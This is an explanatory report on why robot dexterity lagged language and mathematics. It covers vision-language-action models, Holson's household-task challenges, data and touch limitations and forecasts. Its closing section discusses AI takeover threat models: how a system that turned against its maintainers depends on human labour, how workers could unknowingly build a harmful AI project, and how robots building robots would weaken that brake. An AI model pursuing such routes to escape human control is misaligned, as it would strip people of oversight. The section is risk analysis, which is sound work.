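### How a network controls a hand

Recent progress in dexterous manipulation comes largely from vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of these models into phases. Between about 2018 and 2021, roboticists used language and vision networks only to recognise objects and interpret instructions, while a separate, hand-designed controller moved the arm. From about 2022, a single network could turn images and instructions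 directly into movement.

Developers usually train such a model in three stages. They start with a network that has already learned from text and images. It can recognise a teapot and has some information about how people use one, such as filling it with water. In the second stage, robot pre-training, they train the network on recordings of robots doing many different tasks. Many recordings come from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images and the movements. The network learns to predict the person's next movements from the images. Finally, developers train the model further on demonstrations of one task, which is called fine-tuning.

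When the robot works on its own, its cameras take pictures and the model returns a short series of movements for the arms and grippers. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new pictures and repeats, typically at least several times a second. If a key slips in the gripper, the next pictures show it at a new angle, and the model can adjust without anyone having to write a rule for what a slipping key looks like.

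### Holson's household tasks

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of challenges called the Humanoid Olympic Games. Holson works at Robust.AI, which Brooks now runs. He thought displays of dancing and sport missed the point, because people want robots that can do laundry and cook. Each of his five events had a bronze, a silver and a gold task, and he demonstrated the tasks himself.

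Holson tried to choose tasks that would require more than cameras and simple grippers. Three months later, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence had done most of them with that hardware. It fine-tuned its latest vision-language-action model on each task and published the results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

| Event | Tasks completed | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
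| Whole body | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle (gold) | |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out (silver); folding an inside-out T-shirt (bronze) | The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so the robot could not attempt the gold task |
| Basic tools | Using a key (gold); making a peanut butter sandwich (silver); cleaning a window (bronze) | The robot picked the key up from a table, but in Holson's demonstration a person handed it over |
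| Fingertips | Using a dog-poop bag (silver) | The robot peeled an orange (gold) only with a tool, which broke the rules |
| Wet and slippery | Washing a greasy pan (gold); cleaning peanut butter off its fingers (silver); wiping a counter (bronze) | |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports 11 successes in 15 tasks. Physical Intelligence's own account describes ten successes, plus the orange task, which the company did not count. Scientific American probably counted the orange task as the eleventh.

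A task counted as completed even if the robot sometimes failed at it. Across the tasks, the robot succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average. Average progress, which gives partial credit for unfinished work, was 72 percent, which implies that the average failed attempt got about 40 percent of the way. Physical Intelligence had not tried to maximize the success rate. Most of the work went into collecting demonstrations, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of them. Turning the sock inside out needed about eight.

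The company also fine-tuned an ordinary model that had learned from text and images but had no robot pre-training. This model never completed a task, and its average progress was 9 percent. General knowledge of pans and sponges, even with a few hours of demonstrations, was therefore far from enough without earlier practice at moving robot arms. The comparison doesn't show how much the text and images contributed, because Physical Intelligence did not report a model trained on robot recordings alone.

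This is a better test than most robot demonstrations because someone outside the company chose the tasks, so the company could not pick only what its robot was already good at. It also published its failure rate. But it ran the test itself, with its own robots in its own setting, and trained on each task in advance.

### Holson's surprise and his second set

Holson had expected robots to win some bronze medals in the first month or two and most of the others over the next six months, with the hardest tasks taking a year or more. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, which Physical Intelligence's robots lack. Cameras near the fingers were enough because they show the rubber fingertips deforming or the bread giving way under the knife. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" such robots, and he has shortened his estimate for the arrival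 of home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

He also said the same robot might fail with a different sock, on another table or in different lighting. Each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data, so days of collecting demonstrations become weeks or months. He considers reliability and safety the biggest remaining problems. A humanoid that starts to fall has to throw a leg forward quickly and with a lot of energy, which is dangerous to anyone nearby, so he would put arms on a wheeled base instead.

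*Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, Benjie Holson's post announcing a harder second set of tasks, listed a few medals from the first set that nobody had claimed. One was for peeling an orange without a tool. In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era did this 35 percent faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It also unlocked a door 25 percent faster and turned a sock inside out 30 percent faster, and it needed about a third fewer demonstrations for the sock.

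Several of the new tasks require speed, such as catching a thrown egg, whereas in the first set a robot could move slowly and correct itself as it went. A robot must also hammer a nail flush with the wood, throw a yo-yo and help a person carry a coffee table through a door. Other tasks are long or fiddly, such as frying an egg and serving it unbroken, sorting a hand of cards without showing them to an opponent, or putting a cover on a duvet. Robots are allowed up to ten times as long as Holson took, so they have 46 minutes for the duvet.

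Commenters on the first set suspected that robots were only waving a sponge around, so Holson now requires them to clean up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue. The August games in Beijing gave an early indication of how hard the hammering task is. The robots could outrun Usain Bolt, but Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that they struggled to hammer nails.

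Holson said current robots have "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". If he is right, robots now handle objects better than a one-year-old, the standard Moravec used in 1988. But the comparison overstates robots' abilities, because a three-year-old who can take off a sock doesn't need eight hours of new demonstrations to learn the next skill, as a robot does.

### Tests in a laboratory and a car factory

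Google DeepMind's results from November 2026 show how much success still varies by task. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model, which DeepMind tested on more than 200 tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, compares it with an earlier model on some of them. The success rate rose from zero to 93 percent for closing the lid of a black toolbox, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from zero to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

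DeepMind also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot built by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in a container in the order the line needed them. One model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that this took only a few weeks of extra training and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026).

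Moving from a laboratory test to a working factory is an advance, because the robot had to cope with someone else's bins and lighting. But DeepMind called it a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line ran. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the robot would keep up with a human worker.

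### From a filmed demonstration to reliable service

A film of a robot folding a shirt proves only that the robot did so once. It may not show the failed attempts, the training that came before, or how the robot performs in another room. Holson asks entrants for uncut videos, which prevents them from joining the best parts of several attempts, but a robot that fails nine times in ten can still produce an uncut video of a success.

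Customers use a stricter standard. The buyers of transport and security robots whom Moravec described wanted about six months without trouble. A household robot that does one chore a day must succeed 99.6 percent of the time to have an even chance of getting through six months without a failure. With ten chores a day, the required rate rises to 99.96 percent. At one chore a day, a robot that succeeds 52 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of getting through its first week without a failure.

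The factory robot's 96 percent success rate is also far from Moravec's standard. If it picked one bracket a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. A factory can tolerate some of these failures, because brackets are cheap and a worker can pick up a dropped one. Moravec's customers were judging robots that moved around buildings, where a single failure could block a corridor or leave a site unguarded. So his rule is probably too strict for picking brackets but about right for a robot that carries hot pans in a house with children.

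Failures that the robot notices and corrects should not count against it. A robot that drops a sock and picks it up again has only lost time. It isn't always clear from published success rates how much retrying the testers allowed, so different companies' results are hard to compare.

Driving is the only one of the three skills that has gone through this process on a large scale. Google's cars were on public roads in 2009, and the public could first ride without a driver eleven years later. By the institute's figures, a Waymo car has one crash worth reporting about every 780,000 miles, or about once in 60 years of driving 13,000 miles a year. A single passenger is therefore very unlikely to see a failure within six months.

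California's regulators apply a different standard because they look at the whole fleet. Waymo's cars run the same software, so they share its weaknesses. A careless human driver might drive into a closed construction zone once, but three Waymo cars did so on Route 101 on the same day.

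## Why language and mathematics came before dexterity, and how soon dexterity may follow

By late 2026 AI had settled famous problems in mathematics, but few people would have trusted a robot alone in their kitchen. Researchers offer five main explanations. The web has a great deal of text but few recordings of movement. Computers can check a proof automatically, but not whether a pan has been washed properly. Robot hands are crude, trials with real robots are slow and expensive, and language attracted more money. All five may be partly true, but they imply different dates for dexterous robots. Companies can buy the missing recordings within years, but a durable artificial sense of touch may take much longer to invent.

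### Too few recordings of movement

When developers began training language models, people had already filled the web with text for other reasons. Nobody had recorded hand movements on a similar scale. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that a large model learns from. The largest set of robot recordings Goldberg knew of lasted about one year.

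Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, took the larger figure from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, writes that the largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a model trains on 20 trillion tokens, that a token is three-quarters of a word, and that someone reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping:

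20 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 250 words per minute = 60 billion minutes, or about 114,000 years

Many robots and operators had recorded the one year of data in less than a year. Goldberg wrote that at that rate, robots would take 100,000 years to get as much data as ChatGPT had. He expected the rate to change, and most of his editorial is about how to raise it.

The rate of recording soon rose. The robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings by November 2025, about 31 years' worth, and was adding 10,000 hours a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 it had half a million hours. In November 2026 Nvidia released 100,000 hours from a collection of a million, or 114 years' worth, according to O'Shei (2026) in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

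Goldberg's 100,000 years come to about 877 million hours. Collecting them at 10,000 hours a week would take almost 1,700 years. But if the largest collection doubled every year from a million hours, it would reach that size in about ten years. Potter cites Epoch AI's finding that the training sets of language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and at that pace the collection would get there in about five years.

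It would also cost a lot. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert's estimate that preparing an hour of footage for robot training costs 500 to 700 yuan, compared with about 100 yuan to film it. At 600 yuan an hour, 877 million hours would cost more than 500 billion yuan, or roughly $75 billion. Very few companies could pay that, so most have a strong reason to look for methods that need less data.

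The new collections also differ in kind from the one Goldberg counted, which consisted of robot recordings that pair video with the exact position of every motor. Nvidia's recordings show people, filmed from their own point of view while software tracks their heads and hands. O'Shei points out that video of human hands lacks the forces at each joint, touch and the limits of any particular robot's motors. Goldberg had doubted that ordinary video could close the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but software cannot reliably reconstruct exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images.

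Generalist's results suggest that recordings of people are useful anyway. The company first trained its GEN-1 model on data from people wearing inexpensive devices, with no robot data, and then added about one hour of robot data for each task. Generalist reported that GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time on average at tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. Its previous model averaged 64 percent, and a model trained only on the task averaged 19 percent. GEN-1 also folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models. Generalist chose these tasks itself, whereas Physical Intelligence attempted tasks that Holson had chosen. GEN-1 also fell short of 99 percent on some other tasks. Generalist had improved its training methods too, so the extra data does not explain the whole gain.

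Generalist also measured how quickly more data helps. When its model predicts a person's next movement in a task, the error follows a curve:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded movements in the general training, L is the error, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the task. Each doubling of D divides the error by 2^α. If α were 0.1, each doubling would reduce the error by about 7 percent. A company can use this curve to estimate how much data to buy, but not how often a robot will drop the plate, because one badly timed movement can ruin a task even when all the others are accurate.

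Models with a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, soon stopped improving with more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. Researchers had seen language models stall in this way at a much smaller size, about 10 million parameters. Generalist connects the difference in size with Moravec's view that dexterity takes more computation than reasoning. The comparison is loose, because the language experiments used different data and a different measure of error, but it is one of the few attempts to test his claim on learning systems.

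Data also helps explain why robots learned some physical skills before others. Goldberg writes that simulators produce good practice data for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but not for robots that handle things. Handling depends on changing contacts between surfaces, slight bending, and friction caused by microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The running robots in Beijing could therefore get years of useful practice in simulation, unlike a robot learning to wash a pan.

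Goldberg's comparison doesn't establish how much data a robot needs. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 13 years, far less than the 100,000 in the comparison, and has spent only part of that time handling things. Language models also need far more text than any child hears, so the data gap reflects current training methods as much as the difficulty of dexterity. Generalist found that the quality and variety of recordings mattered more than their volume. If methods improve, robots may become dexterous long before anyone has collected 877 million hours of data.

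### Answers a computer can mark

AI became much better at mathematics than at other subjects with plenty of text, such as law. A shortage of recordings does not explain this difference, and Narayanan's point about feedback is a more likely reason. Developers can let a model attempt a problem many times and reward the successful attempts, but only if they can check the results quickly and accurately. Lean can check mathematical proofs and tests can check programs, but no similar tool exists for legal arguments.

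If this explanation is right, models should do much worse at judgments that only experts can grade, however much they have read on the subject. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested one such judgment by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five points, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing.

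When Sarah Wang repeated TASTE in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. In the same months, models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If a general weakness in reasoning had caused the poor scores on TASTE, the newer models should have improved on that test too. So far the evidence covers only one field, and the experts' judgments may be partly a matter of taste.

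Automatic marking explains the success in ordinary language less well, because nobody can write a program that marks an essay reliably. But a program can check a model's guess at the next word against the word the author wrote, and training on this teaches the model to write about as well as the people it learned from. The model needs some other measure of success to go far beyond them. This would explain why language models became competent at nearly everything people write about but exceptional mainly in mathematics and code.

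The same distinction applies to robots. A robot can learn to fold a towel by imitating recordings of a person, but to fold better than that person, it needs something to score its attempts. A simulator can easily score a running robot by its speed and whether it fell, but to score how well a robot washed a pan, someone or something has to check the pan for grease.

### Hands without touch

The two explanations so far concern training, but Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that the machines themselves lack the sense of touch they need. Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure were planning to train robots mainly on video of people working. Brooks called this the wrong data because people handle objects largely by touch, which video doesn't record.

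The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object that has just begun to slip, and others detect stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure the muscles' length and force.

Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds, then tries again with her fingertips numbed. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match from the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles to turn the match the right way round. She eventually lights it, but takes four times as long.

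His more original argument is that deep learning's earlier successes in speech recognition, image recognition and language models relied on engineers first putting the data into a helpful form, even though these systems seem to learn from raw data. Engineers cut sound into short slices and separate it into frequencies, arrange a camera's numbers into a grid, and divide text into tokens. They could do this because people had spent a century or more finding ways to store sound, pictures and writing and send them to someone far away. No standard format yet exists for recording what a hand feels and playing it back to another person.

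Three months after Brooks published the essay, Physical Intelligence's robots used cameras and simple grippers to complete most of Holson's tasks, which Brooks had cited as examples of the dexterity humanoids would need. As Holson learned, a robot can get some information about force through vision. Language models had similarly learned about the physical world indirectly, through text. Brooks wrote that their success without any experience of the world had surprised researchers, including him.

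The numbed-finger experiment is also weaker evidence about robots than it first appears, because the woman had learned to strike matches while she could feel her fingers and lost that feeling only minutes before the test. A robot without touch can learn to rely on vision from the start. Surgeons have long stitched tissue through remote-controlled instruments that give them little or no feeling of force.

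A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He gave the example of reaching into an inner pocket of a bag, recognising several objects without seeing them, and pulling out the right one. If Brooks is right, robots that rely on cameras should do well when they can see the point of contact and badly when they can't. Holson's set of tasks included few in which the point of contact is hidden. When Scientific American asked Holson how robots would find keys in a pocket, he said nobody knew yet.

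Remote control can help distinguish failures caused by a robot's hands from failures caused by how it controls them. If a person operating the robot remotely can do a task with its gripper, the gripper is good enough for that task. By this standard, hardware was rarely the obstacle in Holson's first set of fifteen tasks. The grippers Physical Intelligence used ruled out only two of them. For the other tasks the company attempted, people had successfully demonstrated the movements with the same grippers, but the robot still failed almost half the time.

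Hardware matters more when a robot has to work fast and last for years. Brooks notes that the most common robot hand is still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s, because nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for factories. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, writes that some robot hands have 27 separate directions of movement, about as many as a human hand. Some fingertips contain thousands of sensors, but no hand combines flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability.

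Some researchers are collecting the data Brooks wants. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's and record what they touch, while the wearer feels some of the force through the joints. If models trained on such recordings perform much better than models trained on video, this would be strong evidence for Brooks's view.

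### Slow trials and costly mistakes

A developer can have thousands of copies of a language model attempt the same problem at once, and failed attempts use only computing time. A robot learning to wash a greasy pan has to wait for the pan to fill with water, and someone has to grease it again before the next attempt. If each attempt took 30 seconds, one robot working day and night would need 95 years to make 100 million attempts. A thousand robots could finish in five weeks, but the developer would have to buy, repair and supervise them.

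Robots can also learn more from each failure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, used videos of people to train one model that proposes movements, another that predicts their results, and a third that estimates how close a situation is to success. When a robot failed, the system returned to that situation, proposed corrections, predicted where each would lead and picked the most promising. The robot then trained on the corrected version. Its success rate across seven real tasks rose from 40 to 81 percent without human intervention. The third model also provides automatic scoring, which physical tasks have usually lacked.

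Mistakes can injure people as well as waste time. Brooks, like Holson, worries about humanoids falling, and adds that the danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so large humanoids can be dangerous even if small ones seem harmless. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. An emergency stop button does not remove the danger, because a balancing robot falls over when its power is cut.

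Better robots bring new risks. Generalist found that GEN-1 improvises in ways nobody had taught it, such as shaking a bag to settle an object inside or reaching for something that is falling. The company admits that this can also be a liability. A robot can take a mistaken action without a person carrying it out, unlike a chatbot that only produces text.

The harm that mistakes can do cannot explain the whole order, though. A car's mistakes are far more dangerous than those of a robot arm folding laundry, yet driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers years before any robot could reliably do the laundry. The danger lengthened the testing of driverless cars but did not stop them from learning. They had plenty of data because cars can record people's ordinary driving, and driving involves avoiding objects rather than handling them. The potential harm therefore explains the delay between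 a working robot and a product better than it explains which skill machines learn first.

### Money and attention

The remaining explanation is that machines mastered what people paid for. If so, a neglected skill should improve soon after funding arrives. For example, as online shopping grew, companies wanted robots that could pick up parcels, and suction grippers improved a great deal. Packaging makers adapted their plastics so that the suction cups could grip them. Jointed robot hands had no comparable market and improved slowly.

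Brooks also predicted in 2018 that a robot able to help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. In 2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had expected governments and other funders to pay for the basic research, and that they had not.

But robot hands also received early attention. At MIT in 1961, Heinrich Ernst, supervised by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a computer-controlled hand stacking blocks. Waseda University in Tokyo built its first humanoid in the early 1970s, and Honda spent many years on walking robots. Language models received their enormous budgets mostly after GPT-3 and ChatGPT had shown that larger models worked. That money then sped up their progress, so funding explains the size of their lead better than how it began.

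Robotics now has money too, with billions of dollars flowing into humanoid start-ups, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). If a lack of attention was the main obstacle, dexterity should improve very quickly over the next few years. If it doesn't, despite the spending and the new recordings, Brooks's explanation will look much more plausible than it does now.

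### When dexterity may arrive

Forecasts differ largely because people disagree about these explanations. According to The Robot Report, technology leaders including Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expect learning from vast amounts of data to work for robots as it did for chatbots. They think humanoids could perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. Goldberg agrees that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but doubts it will happen so soon.

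He would start with robots that do one paid job and collect data as they work. His company, Ambi Robotics, has sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of robot data in four years. Its machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help out. They combine learned models with older methods based on geometry and physics, which engineers can test and repair one part at a time. This resembles Moravec's plan to use revenue from simple robots to fund better ones, except that the working robots also supply data. It also has the weakness that Seegrid exposed, since makers may learn little about washing dishes from a robot that sorts parcels.

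In mid-2026, Holson shortened his estimate for home robots from 15 years to at least six, which meant 2032 at the earliest. He had previously assumed that even a demonstration of useful work in a home was far off. That stage is now largely over, and most of what remains is the slow work of making robots safe and reliable. At GEN-1's 99 percent success rate, a robot doing ten chores a day would still fail about once every ten days.

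Steve Newman, a writer on AI, gives no date but lists what a broadly capable robot would need. It would need better hands and the ability to pick out objects in a cluttered room, know where it can safely step, and change its plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs in. It would also need to know facts about its household or workplace, such as where people keep supplies, or whether a nursing home resident's uneven walk is normal or a sign of a coming fall. Newman suggests checking every impressive robot video against the list to see which problems the makers avoided.

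Some of these problems are already getting easier. Language models have been improving quickly at planning, common sense and using background information, and robot developers can use these abilities in their robots. Wheels remove some of the other problems, such as balance and short battery life, though a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or step over clutter. Dexterity and vision are the problems least likely to be solved by progress elsewhere. Even the best models still made most of their mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* in visual perception.

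Brooks is the most pessimistic of these forecasters, and the most specific.

| What Brooks predicted | When he made the prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | January 2018 | No earlier than 2030; by 2040, "I hope!" |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, as an expensive product | January 2018 | No earlier than 2030 |
| The same robot at an affordable price | January 2018 | No earlier than 2035 |
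| Dexterity in robots at work still "pathetic compared to human hands" | March 2025 | Beyond 2036 |

In the summer of 2026 he left the 2018 dates in place but thought the two for home robots were too early. The predictions about hands are hard to reconcile, because if robots' dexterity is still pathetic after 2036 and good hands are generally available by 2040, nearly all the progress has to happen in about four years. He may have lowered his expectations since 2018, or he may count a hand as dexterous well before it matches a human one.

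Brooks says that his forecasts have held up well and, if anything, been too optimistic. But most of them give only the earliest year that something will happen, and a forecaster can usually get such predictions right by choosing a late year. Like Goldberg, he also has a stake in the matter. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he writes that investors have asked him why anyone would need those when humanoids are about to take over. None of this makes him wrong, and his prediction for 2036 is worth watching because it could be clearly proved wrong.

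None of these forecasts gives much weight to the possibility that AI systems will do the robotics research themselves. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that AI capable of cognitive work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery it would need is relatively simple to build. AI systems could design robot hands, write better simulators, clean up video and look for ways to learn from fewer examples. If the main obstacle is how robots learn, many AI systems working on it continuously might remove it quickly.

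They would still have to test their ideas on real objects. Hanson raised a similar issue when he asked Moravec whether faster computers would help machines acquire knowledge. Building a better simulator requires measuring how wet cloth slides over wet steel, and proving that a robot can work for six months without trouble takes six months. Companies can test many robots in parallel, so progress depends on the number of robots as well as the number of researchers. AI research could plausibly shorten Holson's six years, but it is unlikely to speed up testing as much as invention.

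### Can AI do harm without hands?

AI systems that can reason well but cannot yet act physically depend on people to make chips, repair power lines and carry out experiments. This dependence seems to limit the worst risks. A system that turned against the people who maintain its computers would soon stop running, and workers who noticed something wrong could refuse to continue.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give some support to this view in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought. They describe an industrial explosion as a loop in which robots build more and better robots. They expect it to start after AI has automated cognitive work, and to go more slowly at first, because physical tasks are more varied, there is less data on them, and they run into real-world friction. They also write that many ways for AI to take over involve it controlling new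 physical infrastructure. Slow progress in robotics would delay those.

But the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe needs no robots. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did and give each of them instructions. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output by bringing it closer to that of the best workers. AI could also triple output by making all firms as well run as the best ones. The number of manual workers might double too, as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round down to about ten.

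That estimate is probably too high. The best firms may be productive partly because they employ the best workers, in which case the estimate counts some of the gain twice. Instructions through an earpiece also can't give someone a bricklayer's strength or years of practice. But a factor of three would still be enormous, and the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. People who run companies already get things built by paying others, and rarely do the manual work themselves.

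Workers can hold back a harmful AI project only if they know what they are helping with and can refuse. Someone assembling a pump seldom knows what it is for, and a worker who does refuse may be easy to replace. A project that needs thousands of people is still harder to hide than one that needs none, so governments and employers have a chance to notice it. Some harms, such as attacks on computer systems, need hardly any physical work.

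The brake would weaken further once robots could do the work. The number of robots in the world most recently took about six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with plentiful AI labour and today's physical technology, robots that build robots could double in about a year. Going from 4 million robots, roughly the number in factories a few years ago, to a billion takes eight doublings, which would take 48 years at the recent rate and eight years at one doubling a year. They also expect the growth rate to double each time the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, reaching a billion would take five years.

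In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan warns that people take "false comfort" in the difficulty of robotics, concluding that they needn't worry yet about job losses or safety risks from robots. Computer vision was also a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed it around 2012, and he sees no way to rule out a similar breakthrough in robotics tomorrow. The speed with which robots completed Holson's tasks supports Narayanan's warning.

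Narayanan is reassured instead by how long new technology takes to spread. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and he thinks governments should have used those years to prepare for its effects on drivers. Davidson and Hadshar partly agree. They expect that factories will need years to produce millions of humanoid robots, even after someone develops a perfect one.

Manufacturing will delay the spread of dexterous robots only if the robots still have to be built after the software breakthrough. Companies are already building humanoids that cannot yet do much, in the hope that better software will arrive. A new control model can be copied to every compatible robot within hours, so the more robots with capable hardware there are in warehouses and homes when it appears, the shorter the delay will be.
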